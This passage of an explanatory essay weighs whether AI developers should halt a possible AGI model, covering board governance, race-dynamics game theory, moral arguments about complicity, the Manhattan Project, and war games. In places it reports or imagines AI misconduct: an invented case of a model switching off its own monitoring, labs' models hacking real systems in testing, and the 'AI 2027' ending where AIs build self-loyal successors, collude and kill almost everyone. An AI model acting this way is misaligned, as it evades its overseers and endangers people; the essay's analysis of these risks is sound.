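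Coxon also had support inside the company. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger kept his job, which suggests that Anthropic tolerates dissent, but also that dissent alone doesn't stop the work.

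Politicians responded quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Within days, legislators were asking the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Amodei's essay on pacing, and his rivals' endorsements of it, came four days after Coxon's announcement. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that this consensus followed the resignation, but the resignation probably wasn't the only cause. The Hugging Face breach and the July staff letter had already put the companies under pressure. Amodei's essay also ran to 3,800 words and included a three-part plan, so he may well have started it before Coxon resigned. The most concrete result that week was Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, which Altman said OpenAI would match.

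Staff don't always push for caution. In 2023, OpenAI employees used the threat of resignation to overturn their board's decision to fire CEO Sam Altman. A board that plans to halt a valuable model needs to know beforehand whether its employees are likely to support or oppose the halt.

### One order, step by step

Suppose a company with Anthropic's structure is training a model that might become AGI, and a researcher finds that the model has tried to switch off its own monitoring. The timeline in this example is invented.

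1. Day 1: The researcher tells the head of the training team, who asks for more tests before interrupting an expensive run. The model keeps training in the meantime.
2. Day 4: The Responsible Scaling Officer recommends a halt. If the chief executive agrees, engineers save the weights and end the run within the hour. The chief executive might also choose a half-measure, such as extra monitoring, or agree to a halt and lift it a week later.
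3. Day 6: The chief executive refuses. The researcher appeals to the board's safety and risk committee. At Anthropic in October this consisted of the head of a drug company and a former White House official, who would depend on executives for most of the evidence.
4. Day 10: The full board votes. A halt needs four of the seven votes, so if the three directors elected by the general vote oppose it, all four of the Trust's directors must support it. If one of the Trust's seats is empty, the vote could split three to three. One was empty in early October, and under the charter then in force the chief executive could break a tie.
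5. Day 11: The board orders the halt. A chief executive who thinks it a mistake can comply, resign or stall. If he stalls, the directors have to dismiss him and quickly find a successor whom the engineers will obey.
6. Day 12 onwards: The share price falls, lenders ask about revenue, and a rival offers jobs to the whole training team. The founders can't use their special share to remove the Trust's directors, but they can ask employees to help them overrule the Trust. The trustees, for their part, can replace a director who loses his nerve.

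In this example the model trains for ten days after the first warning, even though nobody breaks a rule. A board could avoid most of the delay by deciding in advance that the Responsible Scaling Officer may halt any run for two weeks, and that only a board majority may restart it sooner. An empty seat or a divided board would then leave the run stopped. This works only if the chief executive has no casting vote on restarting and cannot dismiss the officer without the board's consent.

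## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

A board that wants to halt a candidate model will probably hear that someone else will build AGI anyway, and less carefully. In September Amodei argued against stopping altogether, writing that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The same essay called for slowing down. Berkowitz reports that others, including the former Trump official David Sacks, objected even to slowing down, arguing that adversaries with no such qualms would catch up.

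The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If we stop, a rival will build AGI.
2. The rival would build it less safely than we would.
3. If we get there first, we will prevent the rival's attempt or make it safer.
4. So we should go on.

The "rival" in this argument may be another American company, a Chinese developer or someone who downloads a model's weights, and a premise that is true of one can be false of another.

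### What the numbers would have to be

As an invented example, suppose our chance of causing a disaster is 10%, the rival's is 20%, and there is a 90% chance that the rival builds AGI if we stop. Stopping leaves a risk of 0.9 × 20%, or 18%. Continuing leaves a risk of 10%, as long as our success keeps the rival from building, so continuing looks better. If the chance that the rival builds is only 40%, stopping leaves a risk of 8% and is the better choice. The two options are equally risky when the chance that the rival builds is 50%, which is our risk divided by the rival's.

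If our success doesn't prevent the rival's attempt, both of us build. If the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both disasters is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so going ahead leaves a 28% risk of at least one disaster.

| Assumption | Risk if we stop | Risk if we go on |
|---|---|---|
| Rival has a 90% chance of building if we stop, none if we succeed | 18% | 10% |
| Rival has a 40% chance of building if we stop, none if we succeed | 8% | 10% |
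| Rival builds whatever we do | 20% | 28% |

Most real cases would lie between these. In the first case, continuing is still better if our success cuts the rival's chance of building from 90% to below about 44%, or if the rival builds as before but copies enough of our safety work to bring its own risk below about 10%. A company that relies on this argument should be able to explain how it would achieve either.

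The calculation also leaves out time. If stopping delays AGI by a year, and researchers use the year to cut the rival's risk from 20% to 11%, stopping leaves a 9.9% risk, which is very slightly lower than the risk of going on. The estimates also usually come from the company that wants to continue. If its own risk is really 19%, it should stop even if the rival's risk stays at 20%.

### Would a rival build it?

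If one leading American company stopped alone, another would very likely continue, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Chinese developers' response is less clear. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

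The gap is narrower for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that the best of them had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the lag in hacking ability was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in October, did about as well as Anthropic's model from June on three new simulated networks.

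Other comparisons of American and Chinese models seem to contradict each other. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7%, from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. But in a British and American government test of hacking ability in July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). A small difference between two models that both score near the top of a test can represent months of progress, so estimates in months are more useful here. Even those estimates compare only released models. The American companies have much stronger unreleased models, so the true lead is probably longer, unless Chinese developers are holding back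 just as much.

None of these figures shows whether a follower could reach AGI without a leader to follow. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They distinguish between China's own chips, talent and data and what it gets from the United States, including through smuggled chips, espionage and *distillation* (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave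 Chinese models up to nine months behind.

Suppose a follower gets 40% of its yearly progress from the leader's models. If the leader stops, the follower can still copy what the leader has already released, but after that it progresses at 60% of its old speed. A leader that keeps releasing better models to stay ahead therefore also speeds up its rivals. Leaders get some help from followers too. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, found prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models.

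The AI researcher Katja Grace doubts that someone will inevitably build a dangerous technology just because it is valuable. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists technologies that countries have held back for safety or ethical reasons, often without any treaty. Few researchers anywhere have pursued human cloning, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Her examples show that restraint is possible, but it would be harder with AI, because companies have already committed hundreds of billions of dollars to it.

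Grace also argues that if only fear of China keeps the United States from passing strict laws, China could propose that both countries slow down, and the United States would agree. The first premise treats the rival's decision as fixed, when somebody might be able to change it.

### Would the rival be less safe?

A rival could be less safe because it is more likely to lose control of its AGI, or because it would do worse things with an AGI it controlled.

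A company is a poor judge of whether its rivals are more likely to lose control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all admitted that their models hacked real systems during testing, so none of them can easily show that its risk is half that of the others. The claim that rivals are riskier is more convincing when those rivals are open-weight developers, who lose control of a model's safeguards once they publish it.

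Anthropic argued in May that the political system in which the most advanced AI appears will shape the rules for everyone. Authoritarian governments have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, and some of those people refuse. A government that used AGI for this work might not need them.

This is a serious reason to want democracies to lead, but it assumes that whoever builds AGI can control it. If nobody can, it matters much less which country the developer is in. One side can win an ordinary arms race, but Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, warns that the winner of an AI race may be the AI. The point about authoritarian governments also gives Anthropic no reason to race against OpenAI, since both are American companies.

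### When every developer reasons this way

Suppose three companies each estimate their own chance of causing a disaster at 10% and each of the others' at 20%, and all three continue because they expect the others to. They can't all be right about being twice as safe as the others. If each actually has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, and none prevents the others from building, the combined risk is about 39%. If one company stopped alone, the risk would fall to about 28%, and if all three stopped, it would be zero. Each company was right that the others would continue, but they did so partly because they expected it to continue too.

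Grace uses simple games to show when this reasoning works. Two players each choose whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. In the second and third games, building can also destroy everything, which costs both players ten units. These are one player's payoffs:

| Game | Neither builds | We build alone | They build alone | Both build |
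|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race: building is safe | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Building always destroys everything | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| Building has a 50% chance of destroying everything | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

In the arms race, we should build regardless of what the other player does. If building always destroys everything, we should never build, even if the other player does. In the third game, we should do whatever we expect the other player to do, so a credible promise not to build could save both sides. With these payoffs, building alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of destruction passes 45%, and building when the other player also builds stops being worthwhile at 90%. These thresholds depend on invented costs, and human extinction is worse than losing ten times the cost of a research project. A larger loss from extinction would lower the first threshold but leave the second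 at 90%, because once the other player builds, we face the same risk of extinction whether we build or not.

In a more detailed model in the same essay, we do better by putting everything into safety, even under assumptions that would probably lead most people to race. Unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival spends nothing on safety and is more likely than we are to waste a good outcome. Putting everything into safety cuts our chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. But half of our safety work also helps the rival, so giving up the race brings the likely winner halfway to full safety, which is worth more than our chance of winning. Grace says that her models probably aren't very good and that their answers depend heavily on the inputs. The most doubtful input is the share of our safety work that helps the rival,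 because a rival in a hurry might ignore safety work that slowed it down.

### The race to the top

Amodei's defence of taking part also depends on safety practices spreading. In his November essay he explains that a "race to the top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to make other companies adopt them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He reports similar effects at times among customers and in the media.

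There is some evidence that one developer's restraint influences others. Eleven other companies adopted frontier safety policies after Anthropic published the first, and OpenAI said it would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. But in September Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

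The best objection is that a company that tries to make its rivals safer by leading the field also gives them and itself less time to become safe. Amodei says leading gives a company more influence, but he accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy because the company has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead. Nobody can properly check whether the record justifies it, because that would require knowing how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

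Companies can copy each other's loopholes as well as their safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic made some of its safeguards depend on what rivals did, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI did the same within six months. Those two may have reached the idea independently, but competition clearly did not only raise standards.

Even if the race to the top works, it is a better argument for staying in the industry than for continuing with a particular candidate model. Amodei notes that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. A company that held back its best model might not be first to AGI, but it could attract recruits by holding back and could still publish its safety research.

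Sacks challenged the companies in September to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that their calls for pacing were "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favour them (quoted by Berkowitz). The challenge is also awkward for Sacks, who had warned that slowing down helps adversaries. Altman has set a limit on the argument, saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (ABC News).

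### Responsibility for harm that would happen anyway

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined a similar excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975; published in Polish in *Etyka* as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003). In his example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical weapons. He agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. The same excuse would cover almost anything, even working as a hired killer, because someone else can always be found to do it.

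A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover doesn't think this helps. If "the same" includes the fact that someone else would take the job, nothing would change. If it leaves that fact out, acting on the answer can lead to disaster, as when a country disarms alone and is destroyed by an enemy.

Glover thinks it is better to look for side effects that the excuse leaves out. A scientist who refuses to work on chemical weapons can do something useful instead, which his replacement might never have done. He can also campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite, and his refusal may make the work slightly less respectable. Sometimes one refusal encourages others, which encourage still more. Glover calls this a spiral and compares it to a run on a currency, in which each sale reduces confidence and leads to more sales.

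Side effects won't always be enough reason to refuse. Glover admits that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be justified in taking the job. But a frontier developer is not obscure. When Amodei called for pacing in September, the heads of three rival companies endorsed the idea within nine hours (Berkowitz). Endorsements are easy to give, but they show that rivals pay attention to what a leader does.

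Developers can also understate their part in a shared harm. Glover imagines 100 hungry bandits who each steal a villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, to ease their consciences, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, yet all of them go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same principle, a company that brings a dangerous technology forward by a few weeks can't count its contribution as zero.

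Later philosophers dealt more directly with people whose actions make no difference to the outcome because others are doing the same thing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined two people shooting a third at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Parfit argued that both shooters act wrongly because together they kill him, even though neither makes a difference alone. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz reached a similar conclusion about the airmen who bombed Dresden in 1945, although the city would still have burned if any one of them had not taken part. By this reasoning, a developer whose AGI caused a disaster would be responsible for it, even if a rival would have caused the same disaster a month later.

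Fairness is another reason not to continue while others hold back. Glover distinguishes a voter who stays at home, which makes voting no harder for anyone else, from a man who stops helping to push a car uphill, which leaves more work for the others. Pomona College's course notes, *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), add that unfairness may be bad even when nobody has to work harder. A developer that continues while others hold back is like the man who stops pushing, because it makes it harder for them to keep holding back.

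This doesn't mean that a developer should always stop. The writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn said that a brave person refuses to take part in a lie, even if the lie triumphs. Glover tests this principle on a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which soldiers are about to shoot 20 captives but will free 19 if a visitor shoots one. He thinks that a visitor who refuses in order to protect his own integrity cares too much about his own virtue. Similarly, if stopping would raise the risk of disaster from 10% to 18%, a company's wish to avoid doing wrong itself would be a poor reason to stop, but the company would need good evidence that the risk would rise.

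### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known case of scientists building a weapon because they feared someone worse would build it first. Their fear was reasonable at the start, because scientists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, decided that the only way to stop Germany from using a bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. Miller (2005), in *Leaving the Manhatten Project*, quotes him saying that he never imagined the Allies using theirs, even against Germany.

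In March 1944 Rotblat heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. He was already unhappy, but he kept working because he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut, according to *Joseph Rotblat*. Late that year he learned that they had abandoned their project, and he asked to leave. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear Germany would not succeed.

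In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat explains why other scientists stayed on the bomb project. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work, and these scientists wanted to leave discussion of its use until after the test. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how it was used.

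The first premise had been false for most of the project. In 1942, before the laboratory at Los Alamos opened, Germany gave up on building a bomb in time to use it in the war. By the time the scientists knew this, they had other reasons to finish. They tested the bomb ten weeks after Germany surrendered, and the United States dropped two on Japan the following month.

The third premise also held up poorly. The American bomb did not prevent a Soviet one, and may have hastened it, because spies passed on the design and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. The comparison with AGI is limited because a bomb can deter an enemy without being used, whereas a candidate model does not stop a rival from training its own. But AI companies, too, could find new reasons to continue once their original reason no longer applies. They have shareholders, suppliers to pay, and researchers who want to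 see what the model can do.

Secrecy made it harder for other scientists to reconsider. Security officers accused Rotblat of planning to give atomic secrets to the Soviets. He easily disproved the accusation, but they still barred him from telling colleagues why he was leaving, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland (Rotblat). Other scientists who had joined because of Germany did not hear his real reasons at the time.

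A developer that keeps building because of a rival should therefore write down what evidence would show that the rival had given up or fallen far behind, and let its staff discuss that evidence. Anthropic's rule on delaying when no competitor is close partly does this, but it doesn't apply when the evidence is unclear. Rotblat kept working on the atomic bomb for months because he couldn't rule out a German shortcut.

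## What race models and war games predict

In Grace's simple games, each player either builds AGI or doesn't. A real developer also has to choose how carefully to build it, and being careful takes time. Researchers have studied this choice with mathematical models of races and with war games in which people play the companies and governments.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is a random number between zero and a maximum, *µ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. A weaker team can therefore win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works properly with probability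 *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Here *e* is the team's *enmity* towards the rival. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The maximum ability, *µ*, determines how much a team can improve its chance of winning by skipping precautions. Dropping all of them adds 1 to the team's score, which makes little difference if abilities range from 0 to 10 but can decide the race if they range from 0 to 1.

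Suppose there are two teams, neither knows how able either of them is, and both have chosen the same level of safety. Each has a 50% chance of winning. One team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, *d*:

- The cut raises its chance of winning by *d*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. The expected gain is therefore *d* × *se*/*µ*.
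- Half the time the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The expected loss is *d*/2.

Both teams keep cutting while the gain is larger than the loss. They stop when *s* = *µ*/2*e*, or never start if *µ*/2*e* is 1 or more. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 1.5, both teams choose a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% risk of disaster. Each team still has a 50% chance of winning, so reducing safety has gained neither an advantage, and each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.375. If enmity were 0.5, both teams would choose complete safety. If *µ* were 0.5 and enmity 1, they would cut safety to 0.25 and run a 75% risk of disaster.

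### More rivals and more information

Adding teams makes each one less likely to win. A team then has less to lose by making its AI more dangerous, because it will probably never build that AI. With *n* equally ignorant teams, the safety level falls to *µ*/*en*. Five teams in the example above would choose a safety level of 0.3, leaving a 70% risk.

The result also depends on what the teams know. If each team knows its own ability but not its rival's, strong teams can be careful, while weak ones skimp on safety. In a two-team race, a team with ability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 1.5, the winner's ability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5 and the risk is 50%.

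If everyone knows everyone's ability, the leader only has to deter the runner-up from trying to overtake. If the leader is ahead in ability by *D* and sets its safety at *s*, the runner-up can win only by setting its own safety at least *D* lower, for a payoff of at most *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). These payoffs are equal when *s* = *D*/*e*, and a leader that sets its safety higher than this will be overtaken. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 therefore accepts a 70% risk, while a leader that is ahead by 1 can be completely safe.

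The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster when *µ* is 1.5:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

The race is always safest when no team knows any team's ability, including its own. If teams know their rivals' abilities as well as their own, rather than only their own, a two-team race becomes slightly more dangerous when enmity is at its highest, but slightly safer when enmity is 0.5. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when ability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own ability. At a *µ* of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3%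 to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

Nobody can measure *µ* or *e* for the AI industry, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model is more useful for comparing remedies. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them. Keeping abilities secret might also help, but they admit that secrecy could get in the way of trust. It may also be too late to keep developers from knowing where they stand. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers had little idea how close they were to success, but developers now know much more about their own ability and their rivals', partly from published benchmark scores.

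### Luck, waiting and safer technology

In this model any lead, however small, wins the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for races in which a small lead only makes winning somewhat more likely. Revealing abilities can then lead rivals who find that they are far apart to compete less, and rivals who find that they are close to cut safety drastically. On balance, races are less risky when abilities are public than when each state knows only its own, except when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. Under secrecy, a state that overestimates its rival may also put too much into speed.

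A developer with a model that might become AGI therefore has the strongest reason to hide the model's ability if reaching AGI a few weeks before anyone else would decide the race, and much less reason if several companies will reach AGI and go on competing.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states that choose when to use a dangerous technology as they learn more about it. In each period, a state can use the technology at once, wait until it understands the risks better, or use a weaker version that it understands well. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state waits unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the state behind is fairly close, it gambles on an unsafe version. In that case, the shared risk can fall when it catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble.

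Making a technology safer can also raise the total risk by making people more willing to use it. Suppose using an AI system carries a 30% risk of disaster, and two states both refuse to use it. Researchers then cut the risk to 15%, and one state decides this is acceptable. The chance of a disaster has risen from zero to 15%. This is a reason to check what a developer does with better safeguards. OpenAI's stronger safeguards for Astra made each use safer but also made the release possible.

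Waiting is normally sensible when an investment is very uncertain. Tan's *The Suicide Region* argues that the United States and China are instead speeding up investment in AI, even though they acknowledge that it could cause a global catastrophe, because each fears that the other will move first.

### When mutual restraint is stable

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. In a *trust dilemma*, each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will. An agreement to escape a prisoner's dilemma has to reduce what each side gains by cheating, while in a trust dilemma it may only need to let each side see what the other is doing.

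*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) is a trust dilemma, in which a state that understood the risks would race only if it expected its rival to race. People who want the United States to race usually assume that the first state to have superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. The paper accepts this assumption and argues that it also implies three risks. A nuclear-armed rival might attack before the project was finished. A system that could defeat a great power could also destroy the state that built it, if that state lost control. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own government.

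They illustrate the argument with a table of payoffs, though two of the figures need swapping to match their text. With that correction, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A side that races alone gets 2, and a side that holds back alone gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that the other side will also hold back is above one in nine, or about 11%. Even very imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence. But if each side got only 3 when both held back, each would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back.

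Their argument is weaker for AGI than for superintelligence. They acknowledge that AGI might spread gradually through the economy, so that other states could keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. In that case, the reasons for racing and for holding back would both be weaker.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows exactly when one kind of game turns into the other. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The country that builds AGI first gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of finishing first falls from 50% to *x*. If either accelerates, both also suffer a shared harm, *c*, from misuse, war or loss of control.

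A country that accelerates alone therefore gains *G* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If *G* is larger than *c*, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, mutual restraint is stable, although mutual racing is stable too. As an invented example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 30%, which makes *G* 16. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| Shared cost | Both hold back | We accelerate alone | They accelerate alone | Both accelerate |
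|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 46 | 14 | 30 |

When the shared cost *c* is 10, we should accelerate whatever the other country does. When it is 30, we should hold back only if we think the chance that the other country will hold back is at least *G*/*c*, which here is 53%. If *c* were 160, a 10% chance would be enough. A government could lower the confidence it needs by convincing both countries that the danger is greater, or by promising to share the benefits of AGI, which would narrow the gap between *A* and *B*.

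In this model, mutual racing remains stable however large *c* is, because a second racer adds no danger. This assumption is hard to believe, since two hurried projects would probably be more dangerous than one. If the difference were large enough, a country should hold back even while its rival raced.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives. Until it does, the countries earn money from ordinary AI. Restraint can then last even in what would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that a country earns more from ordinary AI when both hold back than it would by accelerating alone. In the example with a shared cost of 10, this advantage has to be more than 0.67 per round if the chance of AGI in each round is 10%, and more than 6 if the chance is 50%. An agreement that worked while AGI was distant could therefore break down when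 a candidate model appeared.

### Leaders and laggards

Most of these examples treat the two sides as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race to superintelligence in which one state has a lead. Each state can pause or race, and winning the race carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

The first case is a winner-take-all race between two equal states that are both fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence. By the paper's formulas, a joint pause becomes stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Once it is about 8.9 times as bad, a state should pause even while its rival races. Between these figures, the outcome depends on how much the states trust each other.

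If a catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good, two equal states could keep to a joint pause. But suppose the stakes are the same and one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning if both pause. The leader then pauses, but the laggard keeps going because it would very likely lose if both paused. A large lead gives the leader time for safety work, but it can also make an agreement harder to reach.

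The leader may have to offer the laggard something in return for restraint. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards of coming first are high, this deal works only if the laggard is neither too far behind nor too close.

Many people would say that human extinction is far more than nine times as bad as winning a race is good. If a government agreed and accepted the 15% risk estimate, the model implies that it should pause even if its rival did not. Governments that continue may think the risk is much smaller, care more about defeat than the model assumes, or never have made the comparison. Roussel and colleagues argue that officials have taken the danger more seriously since 2023, pointing to summits, polls and new safety institutes. This evidence of concern doesn't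 establish that any government considers extinction bad enough to meet the model's threshold for a pause.

A government can also misjudge what its rival wants. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint intended to beat China could cause China to start racing.

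### What players do in war games

Mathematical models assume that everyone reasons well, whereas war games put people in the same position and record what they choose. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. In each turn, which represents two years, a team takes up to two policy actions that it devises and divides its research effort between different kinds of AI. It can keep its choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. One of the last rolls determines whether the most advanced AI is safe.

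Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 of the 43 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Players running companies often told governments how important safety was and then neglected it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, and no team ever did. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and when one did, somebody usually broke it. In many games, the losing side attacked the leader. The best outcomes came when states worked together, or when players paused well before the last stage.

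The game's design helps explain why governments usually reacted too late. The designers set it up so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and they made technology advance faster than they really expected. The three facilitators also helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper, and they had filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The players' refusal to wait is better evidence, because they were free to choose otherwise. Even so, they may have taken more risks than they would in real life, since waiting could lose them the game and a failed gamble did them no real harm.

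In the war games, several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn. Each team's system then had to pass its own safety roll, and one failure was enough to make the outcome bad for everyone. Most mathematical race models leave out this danger because they end when one side wins.

RAND runs shorter games called "Day After AGI", in which players act as senior officials advising the president during a crisis. Girven, a RAND researcher, describes 52 runs of nine scenarios, with each run lasting about two hours. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total number of runs in the hundreds. RAND uses the games to help officials prepare and doesn't offer them as predictions.

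*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of "Two Moonshots", the scenario closest to the discovery of a candidate model. Players learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has passed a test it regards as proof of AGI, and asks for government support. The players had to decide whether to believe either claim, and many wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly.

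The players all received the same briefing, but those who worried most about falling behind China recommended speeding up American work or hindering China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. In Abraham and colleagues' model, this is a disagreement about *A* − *B* and *c*. A model that gives each country a single set of payoffs leaves out this disagreement. In a real crisis, the decision might depend on which advisers took part.

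Other RAND games begin after the harm has started, so they test emergency response more than restraint. One *Infinite Potential* report describes four games about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Another describes ten games, with 119 participants, about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026).

The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop games while preparing "AI 2027". Some players played companies and governments, and others played the AI systems. A person playing an AI can lie, bargain and wait for an opportunity, which a dice roll can't simulate. But the result depends heavily on what that player thinks a misaligned AI would want. The group used the games to find plausible moves for its story, so the story doesn't independently support the games' results.

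### The two endings of "AI 2027"

"AI 2027", published in 2025, is a detailed fictional scenario, so it is not evidence that the events it describes will happen. In it, an American company called OpenBrain is about two months ahead of its Chinese rival when its researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned. The news leaks, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using the model. The story then follows two branches, one for each decision.

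In the "race" ending, the committee accepts some quick fixes and continues. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of to people. The American and Chinese AIs later arrange a false peace and gain control of a vast robot economy. In 2030 they kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

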